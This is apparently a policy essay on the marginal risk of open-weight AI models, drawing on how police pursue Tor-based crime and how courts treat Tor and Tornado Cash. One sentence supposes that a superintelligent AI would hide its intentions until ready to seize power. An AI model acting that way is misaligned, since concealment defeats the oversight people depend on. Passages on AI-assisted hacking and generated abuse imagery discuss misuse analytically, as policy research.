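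### What a criminal could use instead of a new open-weight model

Someone who could not download the latest open-weight model might use a closed model or an older open one, or get help from a person with the necessary skills.

The best closed models are more capable than open-weight ones, but their developers can refuse requests and close accounts. An attacker who knows how to get around these controls gains mainly privacy and reliability from an open-weight model. For attackers who don't, a closed model that refuses to help is a poor substitute for an open-weight one, even if it is more capable.

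An older open-weight model has no such controls, so how well it could replace the new one depends on how much the new one improves on it. A human expert can cost much more than a model. An expert would need 20 hours to break into UK AISI's simulated network, which would cost $2,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, whereas one of GLM-5.2's attempts cost about $46. GLM-5.2 never finished the attack, but if a more capable model cost the same per attempt, a criminal could buy more than 40 attempts for the price of the expert.

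In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) give three conditions that must hold for one model to fully replace another for a criminal. The criminal must know about the other model's dangerous abilities, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They doubt that these conditions usually hold. A criminal may know only the most famous models, or may struggle to set up an open-weight one. Two models with different strengths can also be more useful together. These are reasons to think a new model adds more risk than a comparison of test scores suggests.

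### How far open-weight models are behind

The frontier lag is the time between a capability's appearing in the best closed models and in the best open-weight ones. Recent estimates include:

| Source | Date | Kind of ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
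| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The latest estimate for cyberattacks is therefore about half a year. The table does not show that the lag is growing, because the two organisations used different tests. UK AISI, which compared models on its own tests over time, found that the lag was between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025 and had since shrunk. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen.

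When progress is fast, a lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six to seven months behind can complete tasks only about 35% to 40% as long. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

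UK AISI values the lag because it gives defenders time to prepare. An open release ends that time for the capabilities it contains. Defenders vary in how much they can do in six months. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot.

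For a developer deciding whether to publish, the time until somebody else publishes an equally capable model matters more. Suppose misuse of a new open-weight model would cause 100 units of harm a month, and a competitor will release an equivalent in three months. If criminals would switch to the competitor's model as soon as it appeared, withholding the first model would prevent only 300 units of harm, even if misuse continued for years. The developer can truthfully say that most of the harm would have happened anyway, but the competitor can say the same about its own release.

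### How small additions become a large total

If every developer reasons this way, small increases can quickly add up. Suppose one kind of crime causes 100 units of harm a year before anyone publishes a capable open-weight model. A new model then comes out every month, and each raises the yearly harm by 10%. Every developer compares its model with the previous release and considers a 10% increase acceptable.

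| Release | Yearly harm | Increase over the previous release | Increase over no open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| 6th | 177 | 16 | 77 |
| 12th | 314 | 29 | 214 |
| 24th | 985 | 90 | 885 |

All 24 releases pass the test, and after two years the yearly harm is almost ten times what it was at the start. Repeatedly replacing the baseline is enough to cause this, even if nobody lies or makes a mistake.

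Part of the problem is the use of percentages. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If the limit in the example were 30 units per release, the 13th release would fail. But an absolute limit on each release doesn't solve the problem, because 24 releases that each added 10 units would all pass and together add 240.

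A fixed baseline would reveal the accumulation. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers were inconsistent about which they used. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a pre-AI baseline. It estimates the risk of crimes such as ransomware attacks on small companies, first without significant use of AI and then with every attacker making full use of it. Thinking Machines used a post-AI baseline when it tested its Inkling models.

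*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging an open-weight release only against earlier ones, calling this a "slippery slope". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk could rise undetected if the baseline shifts.

There is, however, a good argument for comparing a new model with those already released. Nobody can withdraw the existing models, so withholding a new one can prevent only the harm it would add. NTIA gave this reason for using that comparison in decisions about whether to restrict new weights. A government that used a pre-AI baseline instead could ban a harmless new model because of what older models had done.

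The two baselines are useful for different decisions. A developer deciding whether to release a single model needs to know what that model would change, while a government deciding whether to allow a series of releases, or a developer choosing a policy for all its future models, needs to know what the whole series would change. The substitution argument fails when someone uses an answer about one release to defend the general practice of releasing models.

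Tor's marginal harm is also hard to estimate, but there is essentially one Tor network, not a series of releases, so nobody can make the harm look negligible by dividing it into small steps.

### Whether any one developer is answerable for the total

Suppose six developers publish equally dangerous models, and criminals use them to cause 600 units of harm a year. If any one developer had held back, criminals would have used the other five models and caused the same harm. Each developer's marginal harm is therefore zero, even though the six together have caused 600 units. If responsibility depended only on marginal harm, none of the developers would be responsible for any of it.

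Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have become ill without its contribution, but some courts would hold every company liable for failing to protect the worker. However the law treats AI developers, the comparison supports a convincing moral point, that a company can't excuse its own carelessness by pointing out that others were careless too.

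Some developers' policies leave room for such an excuse. As of October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies considered competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly, when judging marginal risk. Meta's policy treated a model as reaching its "critical" level only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". Under a literal reading, none of the six models in the example would qualify. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the competitor.

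Rules that refer to competitors can also start a race to lower standards, because one careless developer can set a baseline that others then match. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that companies might even take account of models they only expect from competitors, so each would be reckless partly because it expected the others to be. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* objects to treating any developer's contribution as negligible when there are so few developers. Dividing the total equally among three to ten leading developers would make each responsible for between a tenth and a third of it.

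That doesn't make a developer responsible for all the harm done with other companies' models. The first developer to publish a dangerous capability adds more risk than the tenth, and one that publishes a weaker model may add none. But a developer that justifies its release by pointing to its competitors' releases helps the next competitor do the same, so it should weigh some of the harm that follows when deciding whether to release.

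A developer could reply that withholding its model when others release theirs would achieve nothing and would deprive its users of a useful model. If so, that is an argument for a rule that binds all developers. Anthropic accepted something like this in its May 2025 policy. Under that policy, it might lower its safeguards if a competitor's model already posed a serious risk, but it would then press the US government to reduce the total risk. Nobody in the United States yet has the job of reducing the total risk from open-weight models. The White House began a voluntary review of some closed models for cyber risk in 2026, but The Next Web reported that, as of August, the review did not cover open ones.

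## How police pursue crime when the tool stays open

Tor's defenders argue that police can investigate criminals who depend on the network without closing it. Tor hides only where people are connecting from, which leaves investigators plenty of other evidence. A drug dealer still has to post parcels, someone selling abuse videos has to collect payment, and anyone running a site has to keep a server somewhere. Police have used such evidence to catch the operators of several of the largest criminal sites, but they have caught only a tiny share of the users.

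### What gives offenders away

Tippe and Tippe (2024), in *Onion Services in the Wild*, read the court documents from 136 American criminal cases involving onion services. They noted every method that investigators used, and which one first led them to the defendant. These are some of the results:

| Method | Cases in which investigators used it | Cases in which it first identified a defendant |
|---|---|---|
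| Searching homes and belongings | 73% | 4% |
| Undercover work | 66% | 4% |
| Watching suspects in person | 59% | 20% |
| Tracing cryptocurrency | 26% | 4% |
| Information from accomplices | 21% | 10% |
| Malware that reveals a user's address | 14% | 14% |
| Mistakes in setting up a site | 6% | 6% |
| Attacks on Tor itself | 2% | 2% |

Police methods depended on the crime. Investigators watched 92% of the 63 drug dealers in person, often because the dealers had to post drugs, and caught none of them through a technical attack. People who ran onion services were more likely to expose themselves by misconfiguring their servers, which first identified 6 of the 16. Users of abuse sites leave fewer physical traces, so the FBI relied on malware in its largest operations against them. The three cases that began with an attack on Tor itself all came from a single attack in 2014.

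Tippe and Tippe found their cases through Justice Department press releases, which favour large and successful investigations, and left out 48 others whose documents gave too little detail. The sample also includes only people whom investigators identified. The percentages therefore show how police catch people on Tor, but not how likely they are to catch any particular person.

### Silk Road, AlphaBay and Hansa

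When the FBI closed Silk Road in October 2013, users worried that the agency had broken Tor. Dingledine replied the same day that there was no evidence of this, and the criminal complaint described old-fashioned detective work, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Someone had advertised the new market on public forums in 2011, and later used the same account to post an email address containing the name of Ross Ulbricht, who ran Silk Road. A judge sentenced Ulbricht to life in prison in 2015, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

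AlphaBay's founder, Alexandre Cazes, made a similar mistake by leaving a personal email address in the market's messages to new members. Thai police arrested him in July 2017. By then, Dutch police had secretly taken control of Hansa, a rival market. When AlphaBay went offline, many of its users moved to Hansa, where the police were recording their messages and delivery addresses as evidence.

Investigators can also keep using what they learn about a market long after it closes. *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the operation, which Europol and the FBI announced in November 2026, pursued people who had traded on five markets that were already offline. Europol's analysts traced payments, and police also investigated sellers on forums and encrypted messaging services. The Record reports that four of the five markets had already featured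 in Operation RapTor, which led to 270 arrests in 2025.

TorNado led to 354 arrests. Fourteen countries took part, although Montenegro made no arrests. Police seized more than $234 million in cash and cryptocurrency, 5.7 tonnes of drugs and 209 firearms, according to *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests* (King, 2026). The arrest count leaves out other police work, such as the 159 interrogations of suspects in Finland, which made only one arrest.

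### Playpen and one warrant for thousands of computers

Playpen was an abuse forum with more than 150,000 members. Its founder, Steven Chase, accidentally exposed its server's address in December 2014, and a foreign police force alerted the FBI. One agent told Law & Crime that they then "followed the money" to Chase. Agents arrested him in Florida in February 2015.

The FBI kept the site running for about two weeks after taking it over, and visitors downloaded thousands of images during that time. When people logged in, the site sent their computers malware that reported their real internet addresses to the FBI. According to the EFF, agents used one warrant from a magistrate judge in Virginia to hack nearly 9,000 computers in more than 100 countries.

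The operation led to at least 350 arrests in the United States and 520 elsewhere. American investigators identified or rescued 55 abused children, and foreign investigators at least 186, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man Sentenced to Prison for Engaging in a Child Exploitation Enterprise*. Chase received a 30-year sentence.

Many defendants argued that the search was illegal. With a few exceptions, federal rules then allowed a magistrate judge to authorise searches only in her own district, and most of the computers were far from Virginia. By September 2016, three federal judges had ruled against the FBI on this ground, according to The Intercept (2016). The EFF raised a more basic objection, and a magistrate judge in Minnesota agreed with it. The US Constitution requires a warrant to describe the place police will search, but nobody knew which computers the malware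 would reach until it had searched them.

The appeals courts nevertheless let prosecutors use the evidence. In 2018 one held that the warrant had never been valid and the search was unconstitutional, but that agents had relied on the warrant in good faith, according to Justia's *United States v. Werdene* (2018). A year later another became the ninth federal appeals court to accept the good-faith argument. Engelhardt (2019) reasons in that court's opinion, *United States v. James Ganzer, Jr*, that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and that agents who had described their plan to a judge in detail had not behaved badly enough to need deterring.

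By then the rules had changed to let judges approve such searches when a suspect's location is hidden. The EFF warned that the new rules could also expose innocent people to a search if criminals had added their computers to a botnet.

Playpen is a difficult example for people who want targeted policing instead of a weaker Tor. The FBI hacked only computers that had logged in to an abuse site, which is about as targeted as such an operation can be. But it also ran the site, and one judge approved searches all over the world. If Tor stays open, police who can't get users' identities from the network will look for more intrusive ways to find them, and this raises hard questions about state power.

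### Attacks on Tor and the maintainers' response

In the 2014 attack, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran relays that altered Tor traffic to reveal the addresses of users and onion services. Investigators obtained the results. Tippe and Tippe note that a press release about the police operation that followed reported more than 400 seized onion services. The Tor Project removed the relays and changed its software. It later accused the FBI of paying the university at least $1 million for the attack, an accusation the FBI denied.

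In September 2024, German reporters revealed that the country's federal police had also identified people by watching Tor traffic. From 2019 to 2021, officers monitored relays for long periods and compared the timing of traffic to trace suspects' connections. SecurityWeek's *Tor Responds to Reports of German Police Deanonymizing Users* reports that this led police to at least one suspect, who received a long prison sentence in 2022. The case concerned Boystown, a large abuse forum. marx.wtf's *Law enforcement undermines Tor*, by someone who reviewed some of the documents, describes four identifications. It adds that a Frankfurt court ordered the phone company Telefónica to report every customer who connected to a particular relay.

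The Tor Project replied that its network was healthy and that people could keep browsing safely. In *Is Tor still safe to use?*, isabela and pavel (2024) believed that police had identified one user of an outdated messaging program, and noted that its successor had included protection against this kind of attack since June 2022. They also complained that the reporters had shown the documents to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, but not to Tor's developers, who therefore couldn't tell exactly what to fix.

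heise online's *Boystown investigations* was less reassuring, finding no remedy in sight. Both views may be partly right. Developers can make it harder to find the relay through which a suspect enters Tor, but a network fast enough for ordinary browsing can't fully hide the timing of its traffic from someone who watches enough of it.

Relations between Tor and the police are partly cooperative. Officers use Tor in undercover work, and the Tor Project has long explained its software to them, including in 2009 slides for the FBI and in talks Dingledine gave to Dutch and Belgian police in 2013. But the project repairs the flaws that police use, because those flaws also endanger dissidents. The Chaos Computer Club asked for better protection for the same reason. The maintainers accept that each repair protects criminals too.

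Police, by contrast, have an incentive to keep flaws secret, since a flaw is useful to them only until someone fixes it. In one Playpen case, a court excluded the evidence because the government would not let the defence examine its malware, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2017 to keep the code secret. But most of the cases that Tippe and Tippe studied began with something no Tor update could have prevented, such as a parcel or an accomplice who talked. This suggests that police do not usually need such flaws to catch people on Tor, so a repair is not usually a serious setback.

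### How many offenders the police reach

A large operation can lead to arrests and protect children yet still miss most of a site's users, as the Kidflix case shows. In March 2025, German and Dutch authorities seized the site's server after an investigation that had begun in 2022. Police identified 1,393 suspects by analysing payments and had arrested 79 of them by the time they announced the operation, according to The Hacker News (2025). Some of those arrested had abused children themselves, and the operation protected 39 children, The Record reports. But 1.8 million users had logged on in three years, so police had identified about one in every 1,300.

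Other operations also reached only a small share of users:

| Operation | Users | Identified or arrested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playpen, 2015 | More than 150,000 members | About 870 arrests | 0.6% |
| Kidflix, 2025 | 1.8 million | 1,393 identified | 0.08% |
| Alice, 2026 | About 10,000 paying customers | 440 identified | 4.4% |
| TorNado, 2026 | More than 600,000 on one of the five markets | 354 arrests | Less than 0.06% |

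The percentages are based on accounts, not people, but even if Kidflix users averaged ten accounts each, police identified fewer than one user in a hundred. The user count in the TorNado row comes from Eurojust's *Largest illegal trading platform for drugs taken down* (2025), which describes the closure of the Archetyp market. Archetyp had about 3,200 dealers, so even if everyone arrested in TorNado had been one of them, police would have caught only about one in nine.

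Operation Alice did best, probably because it concerned only people who had paid. Its main target was a fraud in which one person ran more than 373,000 onion addresses, over 90,000 of which advertised child sexual abuse material that customers paid for but never received (Riehle, 2026, *Operation Alice Exposes Fraudulent CSAM Platform*). So the number of sites that police take offline is a poor measure of success. A better one is the number of people they identified for trying to buy this material, which was 440 according to TechRadar's *Global Europol crackdown knocks over 373,000 dark web sites offline*.

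Abuse sites also return after police close them. In 2013 police took over Freedom Hosting, a company that hosted onion services. The operation took more than 200 abuse sites offline and disrupted tens of thousands of users, but led to only dozens of prosecutions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Playpen opened a year later. Five months after the seizure of Kidflix, Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told The Guardian that the larger abuse sites on Tor had 300,000 to 600,000 users each. Europol's 2026 threat assessment found that criminals quickly replace closed markets.

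Most users therefore have little reason to fear arrest. Dan Sexton, of the IWF, told The Guardian that offenders know police are watching these sites but carry on openly because they feel safe. Operators face a much greater risk because they have to keep a site online, retain its customers and often take payments, and a single mistake in several years can be enough to expose them.

A small share of users can still account for a large share of the harm. In the American part of the Playpen investigation, prosecutors charged 51 people accused of abusing children in person, and stopping them may have prevented more suffering than arresting thousands of people who only looked at images would have. This supports the premise that investigation can reduce the harm from an open Tor, but not the stronger claim that it can bring the crime under control.

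### What police can still do about privately run models

Someone who uses an AI model at home doesn't need a parcel, a payment or a site that police could seize. Detectives can't infiltrate a conversation between a person and a program on that person's own computer. The user is even harder to find than a Kidflix member who never paid, because the member still had to connect to a server.

But most crimes eventually involve another person. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using the open-weight model Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children. They said he came to the authorities' attention because Instagram reported his account after he sent some of the images to a 15-year-old boy. Investigators then found thousands of generated images on his laptop. The model's developer played no part in catching him, and investigators did not need records from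 the developer's servers to build the case.

The same case shows a legal limit to relying on prosecution. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, holding that the Constitution protects private possession of obscene material at home if it doesn't depict a real child. The charges of making and distributing the images remained, and the government appealed. If the ruling stands, American police may have little basis for acting against someone who keeps obscene images that don't depict a real child and never shares them.

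Selling or sharing AI-generated abuse images leaves the same kinds of evidence as Kidflix did. In a Danish-led operation that Europol announced in February 2025, police arrested 25 people and identified 273 suspects who had used a website that charged a small fee for access to such images. Police can also arrest the operators of forums that distribute modified models and pose as members to investigate them.

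A conviction for AI-assisted malware also began with an unrelated mistake. Tokyo police arrested Ryuki Hayashi in 2024 on suspicion of using a false identity to obtain a SIM card, and found on his computer a malicious program he had written with the help of free AI chatbots. A court gave him a suspended prison sentence. He had not used an open-weight model, but police could have found the program the same way if he had.

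Victims of intrusions often notice the attack, which gives investigators somewhere to start even if they never learn which model the attacker used. The hacker in China whom Unit 42 studied was exposed when the AI agent accidentally put the hacker's files online. Arresting such a person is harder than finding them. A government that employs hackers won't extradite them, and police can't do much about the Russian group that Ukrainian investigators linked to LAMEHUG.

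The police methods that worked on Tor would work best against people who use open-weight models to sell or distribute something, and worst against people who act alone. A lone offender who makes illegal images and keeps them usually does less harm than one who shares them. But someone making a biological weapon alone might give police nothing to investigate until people fall ill, when an arrest would be too late to prevent the harm.

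### The case for waiting

If arresting individual offenders isn't enough, governments could still respond to early harms by restricting open weights before much worse ones occur. The writer Scott Alexander defends this approach in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He doubts that open weights can last and expects them to cause serious harm, but he would rather wait for that to become clear than campaign for a ban.

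He argues that people hate to pay for protection against a danger that hasn't arrived, but react strongly, and sometimes too strongly, once it does. He cites the September 11 attacks, COVID and the Hugging Face break-in. Because campaigners have limited influence, he thinks they should push for action in advance only if waiting for the first small disaster, or "foreshock", would be too late.

In his view, a superintelligent AI's attempt to take power meets this test because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. Criminal hacking does not meet it because, although hackers with open-weight models might do billions of dollars of damage, governments would act long before the internet collapsed.

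Alexander applies the same reasoning to biological terrorism, although he finds it more frightening. Most people who attempt it are bad at it, and the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. Someone who would have killed one person by mailing anthrax might kill two, and he expects governments to panic and ban open weights at that point.

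He also thinks supporters of open weights might turn out to be right. Open models could make people less dependent on a few companies and help defenders keep attackers under control. If so, a ban would have destroyed something valuable for no reason.

Alexander thinks the strongest counterargument is that biological terrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack while AI is only slightly helpful. The first attempt might then come when an AI-assisted attack could already kill thousands. He acknowledges this risk, but replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should be enough to alarm people.

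### Whether the warning would come in time

A simple calculation can test this exchange. Suppose that attempts occur at random at an average rate of *a* per year, that investigators recognise AI's part in a share *q* of them, and that *T* years pass between the time when AI doubles the effectiveness of an attack and the time when it multiplies it by a thousand. The chance of at least one recognised warning in that period is

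1 − e^(−*aqT*).

Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If investigators recognise AI's part in half of all attempts, the chance of a warning is:

| Average rate of attempts | Doubling every 5 months (*T* ≈ 3.7 years) | Doubling every 2 months (*T* ≈ 1.5 years) |
|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 61% | 31% |
| Two a year | 98% | 78% |

These rates are invented, but they show that the disagreement depends on how common attempts become. A warning is likely if AI quickly makes attempts much more common, as Alexander expects. If attempts stay rare, he could easily be wrong, especially if progress is fast.

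The calculation also favours his argument by counting every recognised attempt as a warning, even one that kills nobody. If the median attack kills nobody, doubling its effectiveness would not change that. Police might find a model on the attacker's computer and report it, but a failed attack would probably not cause the panic his argument depends on. By the time AI can make a typical failed attack succeed, it may already be able to do much more than double the harm.

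Hacking would give earlier and more frequent warnings, but people might not draw the right conclusion from them. Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and closed models have also caused serious incidents. A government or company that did respond might address only hacking, as Moonshot did when it removed cyber-related training data from one of its models.

Tor's history gives another reason to doubt that governments will react as strongly as Alexander predicts. Silk Road, Playpen and Kidflix were all well publicised and led to prosecutions, but none led the United States to shut down Tor. The comparison isn't exact, since a terrorist attack frightens the public far more than a drug market does. But governments can tolerate serious harm for a long time if it falls mainly on people with little political influence, such as abused children.

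Alexander estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about six months, and this lag is another possible source of warning. He mentions it when discussing the danger of an AI takeover, but it applies to misuse too. Tests of closed models would help only if someone acted on the results before people were hurt. His account of politics gives little reason to expect that of governments, although developers and security companies might.

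### What a ban could recall

The argument also assumes that a government can still fix the problem after the warning. Tor's maintainers could end onion services, but a ban on open weights could only stop new releases by companies that obeyed it.

Suppose an attack causes alarm when the best public model makes such attacks ten times as effective, and a ban takes a year to pass. If effectiveness doubles every five months, the best public model will make attacks about 53 times as effective by then. The ban would prevent further increases, but anyone who had downloaded that model could keep it, and an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers.

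A late ban would do more good against hacking than against biological weapons, because old models lose their value to hackers sooner. Waiting is therefore a reasonable policy for many cyber risks, but a poor one for a model that could give a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon. Alexander's test supports this distinction, since a warning that comes after the weights are public may come too late.

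He leaves room for measures that would make the wait safer. He does not object to policies that happen to restrict open weights if they are worth having for other reasons and their supporters admit the drawbacks. Testing models for biological risk before release could qualify, and screening orders for synthetic DNA would not restrict open weights. Police could also record which models they find on suspects' computers. Without such records, nobody might connect the first small disaster to an open-weight model.

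## Who is legally responsible for misuse

When police can't find an offender, victims and prosecutors sometimes try to hold responsible the people who made the offender's tool or kept it running. Courts treat these people differently depending on whether they wrote the tool, operated it for others or took part in the offence. The law is clearest about offenders, since someone who sells drugs through Tor is as guilty as any other dealer. Writing a tool is harder to distinguish from operating it, and the distinction depends on the technology.

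| Tool | Who wrote it | Who operates it for others |
|---|---|---|
| Tor | The Tor Project | Volunteers who run relays |
| Tornado Cash, which hides the source of cryptocurrency payments | Its founders | Disputed, because its core runs automatically |
| A hosted AI model | Its developer | Usually the same company |
| A downloaded AI model | Its developer | Nobody, if users run it themselves |

### The lawsuit against the Tor Project

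A 13-year-old boy died after taking U-47700, a synthetic opioid he had bought through Tor. His parents sued the Tor Project, two postal businesses and the estate of Alexandre Cazes, the founder of AlphaBay. Their claims included negligence, product liability and conspiracy. In *Seaver v. Estate of Cazes* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah dismissed the claims against the Tor Project.

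The court relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law that bars treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. It found that the Tor Project counted as such a service because its browser gives many people access to servers. The parents wanted to hold the Tor Project liable for information about the drug and how to buy it, which a third party had written. The court therefore never decided whether the Tor Project had been careless or Tor was a defective product.

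The Tor Project, a Massachusetts organisation, first argued that a Utah court had no jurisdiction over it, and lost. The court accepted the parents' estimate of 3,000 to 4,000 daily Tor users in Utah as sufficient grounds for jurisdiction. It also said that Tor enables many dark web transactions "that would otherwise not be possible", whereas Tor's defenders say people could make them by other means. The court had heard no evidence on this point. Goldman (2019), in *Section 230 Protects Tor Project from Liability for Tragic Drug Overdose*, objected to both the reasoning and the result on jurisdiction, because the ruling would let people sue any browser maker wherever its users break the law.

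*Seaver* is a useful but limited precedent for Tor. Other courts need not follow it because it is a trial court's decision. Section 230 also gives no protection against federal criminal charges. Some courts have since allowed claims about a product's design to go ahead. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. A future plaintiff could similarly argue that Tor's anonymity is a design fault.

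### What protects relay operators

Section 230 probably also protects the volunteers who run relays. EFF's *Tor Legal FAQ*, last reviewed in March 2023, says EFF believes running any relay, including an exit relay, is legal under US law. A separate copyright law protects services that merely pass material along unchanged, though EFF knew of no court that had applied it to Tor. EFF advises operators to tell their internet provider about an exit relay and label it publicly, so that police quickly realise what it is. It also advises them not to inspect the traffic, because doing so could break wiretapping laws.

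Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a service is a "mere conduit", and not liable for what it transmits, if it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the contents. The Act carried this rule over from a 2000 directive. A relay seems to meet these conditions. A hosting company can lose its protection if it learns of illegal material and leaves it online, but knowledge alone does not remove a conduit's protection. The thousands of notices from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection would therefore create less legal risk for a relay operator than for a file host.

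The rule covers services that people normally provide for payment, so it is not entirely certain that it applies to an unpaid volunteer. Even where it applies, courts can order a conduit to stop a particular infringement. In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a case about pirated copies of the video game *Dead Island*, brought against a man who offered public Wi-Fi and ran Tor exits. It held that the copyright owner could no longer get an ordinary injunction against him but might be able to make him block access, for example by requiring users to register. A Tor relay can't register its users, so an order like that could force an operator to close an exit.

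The Digital Services Act and Section 230 give little support to relay operators' worry that blocking some abuse sites would make them responsible for all the others. Under the Digital Services Act, a service does not lose its protection solely because it takes good-faith steps against illegal content. Section 230 also protects services that block material they consider objectionable.

### Relay operators whom the police pursued

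In 2012 Austrian police searched the home of William Weber after someone used one of his Tor exit relays to distribute CSAM. A court in Graz convicted him in 2014 of contributing to the offence and gave him a three-month suspended sentence. By Weber's account, the evidence included chat messages in which he had recommended Tor for hosting such material. Austria already had a conduit rule, which limits liability for those who only transmit other people's data, but the court concluded, partly from the messages, that he had knowingly accepted the crime. He said he could not afford to appeal, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

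EFF writes that it is not aware of anyone "being sued, prosecuted, or convicted for running a Tor relay". Weber's conviction is hard to reconcile with this, unless one attributes it to his messages rather than the relay.

Russian police arrested Dmitry Bogatov, a mathematics teacher, in April 2017. Someone had used his exit relay to post calls for violent protest, and investigators attributed the posts to him. He spent more than three months in jail and then about six under house arrest before the authorities dropped the case in 2018.

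In June 2018, German police searched the homes of board members of Zwiebelfreunde, an association that supports Tor relays, for reasons that had little to do with running relays. They were trying to identify who wrote a website that called for protests against a far-right party's conference. The website gave an email address at Riseup, an American provider for activists, and Zwiebelfreunde collected European donations for Riseup. The board members were witnesses, not suspects. That August, a Munich court ruled the searches unlawful and ordered police to return what they had taken.

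Of these people, only Weber was convicted, and the evidence against him went beyond running a relay. But a raid or a stay in jail does harm even if a court rules correctly months later. People who hear of such cases may decide that running an exit relay isn't worth the risk, even where it is legal.

Russia has also acted against the network itself. A 2017 law requires anonymity services there to refuse connections to sites on a state blacklist. Tor does not do this, and in December 2021 the authorities blocked the Tor Project's website and much of the network, relying on a 2017 court decision. An appeals court overturned that decision in May 2022, partly because the Tor Project had not been able to take part, but the lower court banned Tor again in July. The maintainers fear that if they built a refusal list for CSAM, blacklists like Russia's would follow.

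### Tornado Cash and developers who give up control

Tor's developers take no share of criminals' earnings and hold nothing in custody. Tornado Cash is a harder test of how far the law protects people who write privacy tools, because its founders profited from it and knew that thieves were using it.

A Tornado Cash user pays a fixed amount of cryptocurrency, such as 100 Ether, into a shared pool and receives a secret code. Anyone with the code can later withdraw the same amount to a different address. If only one person used the pool, an observer could easily match the payment to the withdrawal, so Tornado Cash needs many users for the same reason Tor does. One user wanted to donate to Ukraine without Russian hackers tracing the payment to him, and North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money.

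The founders could originally change the programs that ran the pools. In 2020 they permanently gave up that power in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants, and since then nobody has been able to alter the pools or shut them down.

The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, and six users sued. A federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024). The law allowed the government to block foreigners' "property", and the court held that a program nobody can own, control or change is not property. It called the government's concerns legitimate and suggested that Congress might update the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026). *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, an analysis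 by the law firm BCLP, suggests that the ruling would not protect a service whose organisers keep some control.

In May 2024 a Dutch court had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same lack of control, sentencing another founder, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. Pertsev argued that Tornado Cash's design made it impossible for him to prevent abuse. The court replied that he had helped design it and should have built in a way to act against abuse if he had wanted one, according to Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024). The court linked $1.2 billion in laundered Ether to 36 thefts, and found that he knew about the laundering from group chats and kept making the tool more anonymous. His appeal was still being discussed at a Dutch conference in 2026, according to DeFi Education Fund's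 *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026).

The two courts were deciding different questions, one whether a program was property and the other whether a man was guilty. Still, the Dutch reasoning could count against Tor, whose designers also left out the means of control on purpose. The Tor Project could reply that Tor has many lawful uses, whereas the Dutch court thought Tornado Cash was not a legitimate tool. That reply depends on evidence about how people use Tor, rather than on the fact that the maintainers can't choose their users.

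Roman Storm, a third founder of Tornado Cash, went on trial in New York in 2025. The jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions (Willkie, *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted*, 2025). Prosecutors presented Storm as an operator as well as an author by emphasising that he and his partners had paid for infrastructure, promoted the service and taken more than $12 million in profits (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*).

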